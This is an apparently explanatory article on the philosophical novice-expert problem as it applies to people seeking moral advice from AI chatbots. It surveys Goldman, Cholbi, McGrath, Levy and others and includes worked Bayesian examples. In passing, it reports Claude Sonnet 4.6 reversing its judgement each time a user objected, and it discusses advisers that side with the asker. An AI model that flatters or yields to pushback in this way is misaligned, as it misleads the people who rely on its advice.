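# The Novice–Expert Problem and Trust in AI Moral Advisers

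## The layperson's problem of choosing an expert

The novice–expert problem, in the theory of knowledge, is the problem of how a person who cannot judge a question for themselves can still have good reason to trust one supposed expert on it over another. Philosophers have mostly discussed it with doctors, scientists and court witnesses in mind. It now also arises for people who use chatbots as AI moral advisers, asking them what they ought to do. The person asking is a novice if they cannot judge the question from their own knowledge or do not trust their own judgement of it.

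In a hypothetical case, a woman discovers that her brother, who looks after their father, has been moving £200 a month from the father's bank account into his own. The father has dementia, and the rest of the family does not know about the transfers. She asks two chatbots whether she should tell her sisters. One says she should, because the money is their father's and the family has a right to know. The other advises her to speak to her brother alone and perhaps let the matter rest, since he does work that the family would otherwise have to pay for. Both answers are courteous, fluent and come with reasons. She still cannot settle the question she asked for help with, and she now also has to decide which chatbot to believe.

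Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, describes a milder case from real use in its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its assessment back and forth when the user objected. A later version, Claude Opus 4.7, said the messages were not clingy, although the user had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation. Someone who talked to only one version would not have known that the other handled the question differently.

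### How many people ask

For that study, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. It found about 38,000, roughly 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, but this probably understates the number of moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The woman's question about her brother would likely count as a relationship question, and a question about reporting a colleague as a career one. Claude's users are also not representative of the public.

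*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily. Only 4% use them for companionship, according to Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Younger people lean on them more, and one in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

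Surveys of people who already use AI socially produce much higher numbers. In a survey covered by *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of these "companion users" had turned to AI on career or education matters, 31% on family issues and 26% to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. These are not national rates, because they cover only people who use AI for purposes such as advice on relationships or life choices, amusement, roleplay or romantic chat.

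### From Plato to Hardwig

The oldest surviving statement of the problem is probably in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927). Socrates and Critias are trying to define temperance, and Critias has proposed that it is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists, but argues that it would not enable someone to tell a real doctor from a pretender. To test a doctor, he would have to ask about health and disease and then judge whether the doctor's statements were true and his treatments right, which only another doctor could do.

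This mattered to the two speakers because they had been imagining a household or state that avoided error by having everyone hand what they did not understand to people who did. That plan fails if nobody can identify the people who understand. Socrates also sets a science of justice beside the science of health, so he meant the argument to apply beyond medicine. The contemporary philosopher Michael Cholbi raises the moral version, called the credentials problem, in which people who need a moral expert cannot tell who is one.

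But patients' relatives can also judge a doctor by whether the patients recover or die. Socrates overlooks this when he supposes that the only way to test a doctor is to judge the doctor's words and acts by the standards of medicine.

Modern discussion starts from *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985), which defends the ordinary person's reliance on experts. Suppose a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe it too, even if B has not done the research and could not do it, judge its quality or even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

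On this account, the layperson cannot check the expert's judgment. Someone who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians about her, but that only adds another expert to the chain. Hardwig allowed one important exception, that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on finding that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought that if the experts are divided and nobody can rank them, the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some "nonrational basis". In a footnote, he called the practical problem of a patient with conflicting medical opinions often excruciating and left it for later, insisting only that the patient should not make his own diagnosis.

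The woman with two chatbots is in the same position as that patient. But Hardwig confined his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and philosophers dispute whether these include moral judgements. They also dispute whether anyone should accept a moral judgement on another person's word.

### Goldman's reply

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the question from Hardwig's footnote of whether novices, while remaining novices, can justifiably judge which of two rival experts is more credible. He was responding to Hardwig's 1991 description of the layperson's trust as blind, which he took to imply that such trust has no rational justification. This reading is slightly unfair to Hardwig (1985), who held that deference is rational and that a layperson who could rank the experts should follow the best of them. They disagree more narrowly about whether a layperson can rank experts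 without relying on the word of yet another expert.

Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it. Goldman points out that this doesn't settle whom to believe when two speakers contradict each other, since the hearer cannot believe both. The hearer has to choose based on what they learn about the speakers. Goldman gives the example of a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The person has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

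Goldman defined an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also hold a substantial body of truths, since otherwise someone could qualify by being slightly less wrong than a badly mistaken public. Goldman admitted that this threshold was vague. Finally, the expert must be able to apply this knowledge to new questions. These conditions do not depend on reputation. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, and the belief may be false.

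Goldman also allowed a weaker sense of "expert", for a person who knows the evidence and opinions in a field thoroughly but may be wrong on its main questions. A chatbot that can set out what a dozen moral philosophers would make of the brother's conduct is arguably an expert in this weaker sense, but that gives the woman no evidence that its own recommendation is right. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs, but Goldman's definition loses little if it is restated in terms of answers instead of beliefs.

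Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same main title, objects that truth is too low a standard for expertise. In his example, Max cannot prove anything in mathematics, but a friend who is a world-famous mathematician instantly answers every question he passes on. Max ends up with far more true mathematical beliefs than most people, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it. He may well be right about what the word means, but the distinction matters less to a novice who only wants a correct answer, because Max is an excellent person to ask as long as he can reach his friend. The case bears on AI systems because their competence derives largely from what other people have written. If two systems draw on the same writings, the second answer may add little to the first.

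Experts rate one another by checking who agrees with what they already think, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. Goldman's definition of a novice rules this method out, since a novice has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. If the woman believes whichever chatbot matches her first reaction, she is relying on the judgement she consulted the chatbots to replace.

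Her remaining options depend on which of an expert's statements she can check. Goldman called a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can tell. Some esoteric statements use technical terms that the novice does not understand. Others, including most moral advice, are easy to understand but the novice still cannot assess them, as with "you should tell your sisters." The two chatbots' answers will also contain some exoteric statements, which she can check by looking up what a paid carer costs or reading the bank statements. But the conclusion she wants does not follow from these statements alone.

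A statement can also change from esoteric to exoteric over time. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could tell whether that was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to fix an air-conditioning system can see that it runs again after a repair. Such checks let a novice recognise an expert without becoming one, which is the gap in Socrates' argument. It is much harder to say whether moral advice ever becomes checkable in this way.

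Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

- The arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's.
- The agreement of other supposed experts with one side or the other.
- Appraisals of the two by people able to rate experts, including the degrees and licences that institutions have granted them.
- Interests and biases that could distort what either expert claims.
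- The track record of each, meaning how often their past answers proved correct.

Hardwig had already accepted other experts' opinions and the expert's interests as grounds for trust or doubt. He gave little weight to laypeople's assessments of arguments, because he thought only experts could judge whether a point was good, and he did not discuss checking an expert's past answers against what happened. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence, but conceded that novices can seldom obtain one. A juror listening to rival expert witnesses, for example, cannot leave the court to look up how often each has been right. Goldman summed up his findings as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

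### How far an adviser's word should move belief

Goldman also proposed measuring the worth of an expert's opinion by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the expert would give a certain answer if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would give the same answer if it were false.

Suppose that an adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. The adviser says yes with probability 0.7 if the true answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is 7 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A novice who starts at even odds and hears a yes moves to odds of 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. A novice who hears the same answer but started out thinking yes only 20% likely, odds of 1 to 4, moves to 7 to 12, or about 37%.

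When two advisers contradict each other and each is right 70% of the time, their ratios of 7/3 and 3/7 cancel, and the novice is back at even odds. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, the novice should side with the better one, but with only about 61% confidence. Both results assume that the advisers make their mistakes independently. So unless the woman has reason to think one chatbot is much more reliable than the other, their disagreement should leave her close to where she started.

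A single accuracy figure can also mislead when an adviser tends to side with the asker, because its disagreement is then stronger evidence than its agreement. Suppose people ask an adviser "was I in the right?", and half of them were. It answers yes to 95% of those who were in the right and to 55% of those who were in the wrong. It is therefore correct for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, which again averages 70%. A yes has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.55, so it moves a person from even odds to about 63% confidence that they were in the right. A no is nine times as likely when the person was in the wrong, so it should move them to 90% confidence that they were in the wrong.

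### How a chatbot comes by its answers

All these calculations require a figure for reliability, and the woman has none for either chatbot. Developing a chatbot does not produce such a figure for moral questions.

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, correcting its errors. The model can then plausibly continue almost any piece of writing, including either side of a family quarrel. Developers next adjust it towards the kind of answer they want. In one common method, human raters compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, written principles replace some of the human ratings. Anthropic used the second method to try to improve Claude's advice on relationships. It wrote artificial scenarios and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the responses against the company's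 constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

In training, a moral answer is compared with what people have written, what raters liked, or what the developer put in its principles, never with an independent record of what was right. The answers may still be good, since human writing contains a great deal of moral sense and raters may well prefer sound advice to bad. But the process yields no figure, such as 70%, that a user could put into the calculation. It also makes nearly every answer fluent. If wrong answers are as polished as right ones, polish has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the woman should give it almost no weight.

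## Philosophical arguments: can a moral expert be recognised?

To measure how reliable a chatbot is on moral questions, someone would have to go through its past answers and mark which were right. Several philosophers have argued that novices cannot do this, and that they have no other good way of identifying a moral expert. Most of them doubt that novices can recognise moral experts, not that such experts exist. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of the profession, found that the vast majority of philosophers believe moral expertise exists.

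### The credentials problem

Cholbi published the credentials problem in 2007. In outline it has four steps:

1. People look for a moral expert because they cannot work out the answer to some difficult moral question themselves.
2. To have good reason to trust a supposed expert, they must be able to tell whether that person's advice on such questions is correct.
3. Telling whether the advice is correct takes roughly the moral knowledge that an expert has.
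4. So people who lack this knowledge cannot identify an expert, and people who have it do not need one.

If this is right, it makes no difference how many moral experts there are. The people who need them still can't find them.

Cholbi explains in a later chapter, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018), why experts do not need one another. Two quantum physicists who disagree can examine each other's reasoning, so neither has to take the other's word. An apparent counterexample is the lawyer who hires another lawyer because "a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client". Cholbi answers that this lawyer's personal stake has made his judgement less reliable, so he is temporarily a non-expert consulting an expert. By the same reasoning, a professor of ethics whose own brother had taken the money might be no better placed than the woman in the example.

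The weak point in the credentials problem is its claim that people must be able to judge the advice itself to recognise a moral expert. Socrates made the same claim about doctors, but it fails there because relatives can see whether patients recover. The credentials problem therefore also needs the premise that morality has nothing comparable to a patient's recovery.

### McGrath and the missing independent check

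Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has defended a premise of this kind in several papers, among them *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011). Anyone can test a weather forecaster by waiting a day and looking out of the window, which takes none of the forecaster's skill. Disputed moral questions seem to lack an independent check like this. If the woman says nothing and her family stays on good terms, someone who thought she should have told her sisters can accept every fact about how things turned out and still think she did wrong.

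McGrath used this point to argue for scepticism about controversial moral beliefs. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she assumes that people should give the opinions of their epistemic peers as much weight as their own, where peers are those they have reason to think equally smart and informed on a subject. She also assumes that everyone should treat everyone else as a peer on moral matters, because nobody has an independent way to identify moral experts. If both assumptions hold, anyone with a disputed moral view has no more reason to think their opponents mistaken than to think themselves mistaken. McGrath concludes that they do not know the view to be true.

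A novice may have no view to give up, but if nobody can show that one person is a better moral judge than another, the woman has no reason to prefer one chatbot to the other, or either chatbot to a stranger on a bus.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath said that she starts from the view that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If so, people who think more about ethics should be better placed to answer them, and deferring to them should seem as normal as deferring to a physicist. But it seems odd for a man to give up meat only because his wife told him that eating it is immoral. McGrath holds that moral deference is acceptable in principle, and she explains the oddity by saying that moral experts are unusually hard to identify. She rejects the alternative explanation that there are no moral truths to defer about.

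She also distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. Pure deference means adopting someone's moral view because their moral judgement is better, when both people have the same facts. A student who believes a historian's claim that a certain Nazi was the worst of them is deferring impurely, because the student is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each man did. Deference is also impure when someone defers because they are tired or too involved to think straight. Montaigne's advice, as she recalls it, was to settle a quarrel by asking a passing stranger. The missing check is a problem mainly for pure deference. If a chatbot's advice depends on what home care costs, or on what the law allows a relative to do with a parent's money, the woman can look those things up.

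Easy moral questions are another exception. Cholbi observes that almost everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving people, harming them or breaking promises, so a novice can mark an adviser's answers to questions that involve only these presumptions. This test would expose a terrible adviser but would do little to distinguish between the others. Suppose that 99% of reliable advisers pass it and so do 90% of unreliable ones. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would raise a novice's confidence that the adviser is reliable from 50% to about 52%. The test would be more useful if performance on easy questions predicted performance on hard ones, but checking this would require someone to mark the answers to the hard ones.

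Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that people can also judge the answers to some disputed moral questions. He thinks supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably believe that their opponents are wrong. McGrath had already conceded, in response to the philosopher Nathan King, that people need not always have been moral peers, though she maintained that they are now. Sherman's argument helps people who already hold a well-supported view, but someone who has no settled opinion on a question, or does not trust her own, cannot use it to judge anyone's answers.

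### Goldman's other sources of evidence

Without a way to check moral verdicts, there is no track record, so a novice would have to rely on the other four sources on Goldman's list. Those are also weak, at least as reasons to adopt someone's moral verdicts.

A novice who judges the content of two people's moral arguments is already doing the moral reasoning they wanted help with. Goldman suggested that a novice could instead watch how well each side answers the other's points. Harris (2024) argues in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* that success at this may even count against a speaker. In his example of a debate between a flat-earther and a scientist, the flat-earther can prepare replies to the few standard reasons to think that the earth is round, while the scientist cannot prepare for an unlimited supply of bad arguments that it is flat. Harris adds that a fake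 expert can now use a language model to write replies that look credible.

Agreement among moral experts helps only a novice who already knows who those experts are. Credentials are also of limited help to a novice. A doctorate in ethics shows that the examiners thought well of a candidate's scholarship and reasoning, but a candidate can earn one by defending either side of most moral disputes.

An adviser's interests are the easiest to judge. Nobody needs moral training to discount the brother's opinion on whether he may keep the money. But this only gives the woman a reason to distrust certain advisers, not a reason to trust the others, since a person with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

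So the list is of almost no use for morality, which is hard to reconcile with practice. Hospitals put ethicists on committees, governments ask them for advice, and journalists quote them. If laypeople can't recognise a moral expert, it is unclear what the people who appoint ethicists are looking for. Perhaps they don't want someone whose verdicts they can simply adopt. Dowding, of the Australian National University, argues that people should accept advice on moral issues from certain agencies, but that the authority of this advice does not come from any individual's superior moral knowledge.

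### Experts on what moral theories imply

Another possibility is that ethicists know a good deal about moral theories without knowing which of them is true. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, calls such people weak moral experts. They know a set of moral theories that might be correct, and they can reliably work out what each implies, given the facts of a case. A strong moral expert knows the correct theory and can work out what it implies. Mintz-Woo compares this to the distinction in logic between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true.

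He thinks that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but he does not rely on their being strong ones. Political scientists or literary critics might have found the correct theory just as often as philosophers have. Citing Cholbi, he adds that even if one profession did hold the right beliefs more often, nobody has a generally reliable way of telling which one.

Novices should find weak experts easier to recognise. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, and a follower of Kant may disagree about whether the brother acted wrongly, but they can agree about what utilitarianism implies if the father has plenty of money left. Such agreement between people who reject each other's theories is evidence that they have the implications right.

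Cholbi would not accept this as moral expertise. On his view, a moral expert must be someone whose moral advice others are justified in trusting, and she must also know the best moral theory and use it to support her advice. If utilitarianism is correct, then, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian. The theory requirement makes the credentials problem worse, because a novice would need to know which theory is correct to confirm that someone is an expert, and philosophers have not settled that question.

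Weak expertise can still be useful in practice. If the woman learned that several quite different theories all gave her reason to tell her sisters, she would not need to know which theory was true. When the theories conflict, she has to choose between them herself. Mintz-Woo thinks her choice will at least be better informed. That is probably true, but it will not reassure someone who distrusts her own moral judgement.

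Jones and Schroeter (2012) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Moral expertise*. They think sceptics have focused too much on overall verdicts about what is right, whereas moral expertise typically has many components and covers limited domains. A hospice nurse, for instance, might be unusually good at noticing when a frail patient agrees to something out of fear, but have no views about utilitarianism. Some of these components can be checked, since the patient may later say he was afraid.

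### Trust without an independent check

Some philosophers reject the demand for an independent check. Paulina Sliwa, who defended moral testimony in 2012, considers it too strong because people cannot verify even their own past moral verdicts without using moral judgement. If the lack of an independent check made it unreasonable to trust others on moral questions, it would be equally unreasonable to trust oneself.

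This reply seems right. McGrath could accept part of it, since she already doubts that people know their controversial moral views to be true, but few people would extend that doubt to all their moral judgements. However, the reply does not help the woman choose between two advisers who contradict each other, because it shows only that a person may reasonably trust a moral judge without proof of reliability.

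Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, comes closer to a method by asking how a person prepared to make the judgement. People who face a hard moral decision seldom trust their first reaction. They gather facts, think about similar cases, look for bias in themselves and talk to others, and they expect to judge better afterwards, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. When they look back, they can often say what their first reaction missed. So most people already believe that this kind of preparation makes moral judgement more reliable, although they have no independent check.

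Lohmar then imagines an average person who gets more and more of this preparation. First, she can spend some of her best hours each week thinking about how much to give to charity. Next, she gains access to the literature on the question and the skill to assess it. Finally, she discusses her views with others who have had the same advantages and revises them in response to objections. It would be strange if none of this made her more reliable. She now has the traits of a moral philosopher, so moral philosophers are probably more reliable on moral questions than the average person. Lohmar does not claim that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers.

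The argument gives novices something observable to look for, but moral philosophers with the same preparation still reach opposite conclusions, so it doesn't help a novice decide which of two philosophers to believe. Preparation might also make people better at defending what they already thought. Lohmar answers that controversy with colleagues should offset this. Whether philosophers get the right kind of correction is disputed. Jesper Ryberg doubts that philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's in the way that experts' intuitions are in other fields. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies that philosophers do receive enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. However, much of this feedback presumably comes from other philosophers, so it could produce agreement within the profession without making anyone more accurate.

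Julia Driver compares moral experts with art experts, whom people recognise by how convincing their explanations are. A critic points out how the light falls in a painting, and the viewer looks again and sees it. Similarly, one of the chatbots might mention that the father may need the missing money for a care home, and the woman may see at once that this matters. She has then learned something without taking it on trust. But an explanation can convince by leaving things out, and she has no way of noticing a consideration that neither chatbot raised. A skilled talker could also easily convince her without being a moral expert.

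### Judging advice by its results

A more ambitious reply is that moral advice can be checked independently by looking at the lives of the people who follow it. Imagine a close-knit village where an older woman gives advice and her neighbours see what happens to those who act on it. Suppose a man follows her advice about a quarrel with his son, his life visibly improves, and nothing else significant has changed. The villagers can infer that the advice was probably correct. If this happens in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the woman knows something about how people ought to act.

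The villagers need some moral judgement to do this. They have to recognise, for example, that a father and son are better off speaking to each other than not. But people can make such elementary judgements and still need advice on harder matters. If the check works, it avoids the credentials problem, because the novice judges the results of the advice rather than the advice itself.

An improvement in the advisee's life is evidence of good advice when the advisee's welfare matters most, but it is much weaker evidence when the advice harms other people. If the woman keeps quiet, she may be happier and her brother certainly will be, but her father has lost his money and cannot complain because of his dementia. This check also fails when people disagree about whether results are what counts. Showing that everyone got on better without knowing will not persuade someone who thinks the sisters had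 a right to know.

The villagers also cannot see what would have happened if the man who made peace with his son had waited a month. The condition that nothing else of significance changed is meant to deal with this, but something else usually does change in the time a family quarrel takes to heal.

The older woman's success as an adviser might also come more from knowing the village well than from special insight into morality. This rival explanation is a problem for a philosopher who wants to show that moral knowledge exists. A villager looking for good advice has less reason to care, although the woman's advice may be worth less to strangers if the explanation is right.

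### Levy's objection to the list in any field

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are appropriate and that people use them. But he thinks they have a defect unrelated to morality, which is that they only extend a novice's existing trust to new people and new claims. Someone who trusts universities treats a university degree as a sign of expertise, while someone who distrusts them looks for the approval of other institutions. Both are applying Goldman's criteria, and neither can tell from them that their initial trust or distrust was mistaken.

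Levy argues that using the list as a corrective would require novices to answer questions that only experts can answer. For example, agreement among scientists counts for less if they are merely following one another, as climate contrarians accuse mainstream researchers of doing. But all scientists rely heavily on colleagues, and the proper amount of reliance varies between fields, so assessing the accusation takes detailed knowledge of the field. Novices face the same problem with track records. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, which shows that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

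Levy compares a novice's choice between rival experts with epistemic trespassing, in which experts judge questions outside their own fields. Trespassing experts are usually unreliable, and people should discount what they say. The novice does much the same with less knowledge, so Levy thinks the novice should distrust the result. He wants philosophers to give up the novice–expert problem and work on improving the trust that people start with.

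Levy is arguing against more hopeful philosophers. Elizabeth Anderson holds that citizens have a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that a web search will often show where someone ranks, from people with a first degree up to leading researchers. Johnny Brennan, with more reservations, suggests that novices can choose better if they examine how they assess experts. Levy replies to Anderson that in persistent disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of those who spread doubt about established science.

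Levy's case is strongest for the disputes he mostly discusses, which are long-running public ones where one side has worked to look credible. He says of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now", and he may be right about climate change. The remark is less convincing for AI advisers that are a few months old, because nobody has had time to compare them. His argument also leaves open the possibility that a novice's judgement is poor but better than chance, which would still help someone who must choose today.

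His account also applies to morality, though slightly differently. A novice in virology knows almost nothing about viruses, whereas a novice in Cholbi's sense already has a good deal of basic moral knowledge to build on. If one chatbot had told the woman to take the father's savings as well, she would have been right to trust it less on everything else. The criteria are least helpful to people who start with mistaken moral beliefs, such as someone brought up to believe that sons may take what they like from their parents.

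### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Rico Hauswald calls choosing between two AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem, according to Bell's (2026) Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. A prior question is whether an AI system could be an expert at all. On most accounts of testimony, a speaker testifies only if they intend to communicate something. Bell presumes that present AI systems have no intentions or other mental states, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. If he is right, a chatbot does not literally testify, and so is not an epistemic authority, a person whose word deserves weight because of their superior knowledge or ability.

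Hauswald would change the concept of epistemic authority to include AI systems, partly because people already defer to things that have no beliefs. Bell replies that new definitions do little to help anyone decide what to rely on. He proposes that philosophers reason about an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, and keep only the conclusions that depend on features AI systems share with human testifiers.

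Cholbi's and McGrath's arguments depend on what the novice lacks, so they apply to a chatbot as much as to a priest. Lohmar's depends on how preparation affects human judgement, which people know from their own experience. Chatbots are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and some produce reasoning at length before they answer, but nobody knows from their own experience how this affects a machine's moral judgement. It may help, but showing that would require answers to hard moral questions already marked right or wrong.

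The definition of an expert is a smaller obstacle. Goldman's original definition requires a stock of true beliefs, but Goldman (2018) proposed another, on which experts in a field are people who can help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems in it or carry out tasks they could not manage alone. That wording does not require beliefs, so a chatbot that reliably helped people to see what they ought to do would seem to meet it.

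Expertise in Goldman's sense depends on whether a system is built so that its answers follow the truth. A system can meet this condition without caring about truth, as a thermometer does when it gives the correct temperature because its maker built it to respond to heat. Language models could therefore be experts even if, as critics also charge, they are indifferent to truth because their developers train them to produce text that resembles what people write. In arithmetic or programming, developers can reward correct answers and penalise incorrect ones, but they have no comparable record of right answers to moral questions. Any moral expertise a chatbot has therefore probably comes from the moral knowledge of the people whose writing and ratings shaped it, and it will tend to inherit their shared mistakes.

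Indifference does deprive novices of one way they judge human advisers. Cholbi (2007) objected to definitions under which someone could be a moral expert yet be unmoved by her own moral advice, though he did not think that adding motivation to the definition would help non-experts identify the experts. Still, people notice whether advisers follow their own advice, and a friend who urges honesty but is known to lie loses some credibility. The woman cannot judge a chatbot by how it treats its own father and sisters, because it has none.

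An adviser's manner is not much help in recognising expertise. The philosopher David Matheson has suggested that laypeople look for experts who take opposing views seriously and admit their mistakes. Harris objects that unreliable people often feign these traits. Such signs are even harder to interpret in chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, revised its opinion of a user's text messages each time the user objected, but any one of those revisions would have looked like open-mindedness on its own.

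### Feedback from very many users

Judging advice by its results might seem to suit AI systems better than it suits a village elder. The elder advises perhaps a few hundred people in her life, while Anthropic's sample alone contained tens of thousands of people asking for guidance. Following up even a small share of them a year later would provide more cases than any human adviser has had.

The large number of cases would remove some of the luck, but people who take advice would still differ from people who don't. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 users to talk openly with an estranged relative, and the advice makes no difference to anyone. Half of the users come from fairly warm families, where 70% of such quarrels heal whatever anyone does, and half from bitter ones, where 20% do. Users from warm families find the advice easier to follow, so 40 of those 50 take it, compared with 10 of the 50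 from bitter families.

| | Users | Quarrels that heal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 50 (40 warm, 10 bitter) | 28 + 2 = 30 | 60% |
| Did not follow it | 50 (10 warm, 40 bitter) | 7 + 8 = 15 | 30% |

The followers do twice as well even though the advice is useless. The result would be the same with a million users, though it would look more impressive.

A researcher could avoid this by assigning users at random to different advice and comparing the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed it. That would properly test some questions, such as whether families fare better when people raise a money dispute with one relative or with everyone. It would also raise ethical questions, because users would be making serious decisions on advice chosen at random. The researcher would also have to decide whose lives to measure. A survey of users would reach the woman but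 not her father, and a user may be content with how things went because the chatbot took her side.

Even good data of this kind would soon be out of date. The villagers can rely on the elder's record because she is the same person from one year to the next. Developers replace their systems every few months, and the newer version may advise differently, as Claude Opus 4.7 did about the text messages. By the time researchers knew how one version's users had fared after a year, most people would be using another. The elder also knows both the father and the son, whereas a chatbot usually has only one party's account of the quarrel, so a bad result may reflect what the user left out.

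The villagers can also see the results for themselves. A chatbot's user sees only her own case, and other people's cases are in private conversations held by the developer. Someone would have to collect and publish the results before she could use them as evidence, and she would then have to decide whether to trust whoever did so.

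## Philosophical arguments: is it right to defer on moral questions?

Suppose a trustworthy researcher published such results, and the woman learned from them that one of the two chatbots was nearly always right about family disputes. Its answer would then be good evidence of what she ought to do. Many philosophers think there would still be something wrong with simply adopting it, though they disagree about what.

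### The puzzle of moral testimony

The usual example of moral deference is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Most people find this odd, as they do McGrath's case of a man who gives up meat on his wife's word, but they would not find it odd if Eleanor believed the same friend about whether animals can suffer.

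Eleanor is accepting moral testimony, a statement that an act is right or wrong, offered for others to believe on the speaker's word. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, states the puzzle in terms of knowledge. If the friend knows that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor can apparently come to know it too by believing her, and it is hard to see how gaining knowledge could be a mistake. Hills rejects the answer that there is no moral knowledge to gain, because that would be a reason to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who dislike Eleanor's reliance on her friend usually think she should make up her own mind.

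Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, made the puzzle clearer with an imaginary app. People depend on Google Maps to find a restaurant, but depending on a Google app that answered moral questions equally well would seem wrong to many people, including Howell. Like McGrath, he assumes that moral questions have objective answers, so he can't explain the difference by denying that they do and needs another explanation.

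Howell counts a person as deferring only if someone else's opinion sustains the belief, so a woman who comes to see the point of a chatbot's advice for herself is no longer deferring. Relying on someone for empirical facts seems harmless to him, as it does to McGrath. He finds it somewhat troubling to ask a priest how to weigh two values one already holds, such as honesty and honouring one's parents, and most troubling to take from the priest a value one did not hold before. The woman with two chatbots is probably asking for help with weighing, since she already cares about honesty, her father's welfare and her brother's work, and wants to know which should take priority.

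Philosophers call those who object to moral deference pessimists, and Robert Hopkins divided them into two camps. Some think moral testimony cannot give the hearer knowledge. Others think it can, but that the hearer should not rely on that knowledge.

### Whether moral testimony gives knowledge

One argument for the no-knowledge view is that moral knowledge is a skill. Nobody learns to swim by hearing an explanation, and learning to be kind without being patronising may be similar. Hills accepts that some moral knowledge is like this. But some of it is knowledge of propositions, such as that one should be kind and not patronising, and she sees no reason why a person could not learn those from someone else.

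Another argument against moral deference, the credentials problem, is that a novice who cannot identify a moral expert may have no good reason to believe one. Hills replies that a person seeking moral advice does not need a friend who is right about every moral question, only one with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand. Howell adds that people ask strangers for directions without first checking that they are reliable. If a source could give knowledge only after a second source had confirmed its reliability, the second would need a third, and so on, and nobody would ever know anything.

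This helps Eleanor more than it helps the woman, whose advisers contradict each other. Howell accepts that disagreement might undermine testimony, but he doubts that it explains why moral deference seems odd. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet needing a friend to say so would be even stranger than Eleanor's behaviour. He also imagines a man with amnesia who has forgotten his moral opinions and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong. His former self had no motive to mislead him and was presumably as good a judge as he is now, but it still seems wrong for him to readopt the belief on that basis.

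The difficulty of finding a reliable adviser may well stop people from gaining moral knowledge by testimony, but that difficulty depends on their circumstances. Howell thinks the unease about moral deference would remain even if everyone knew that Google Morals was reliable.

### Moral understanding

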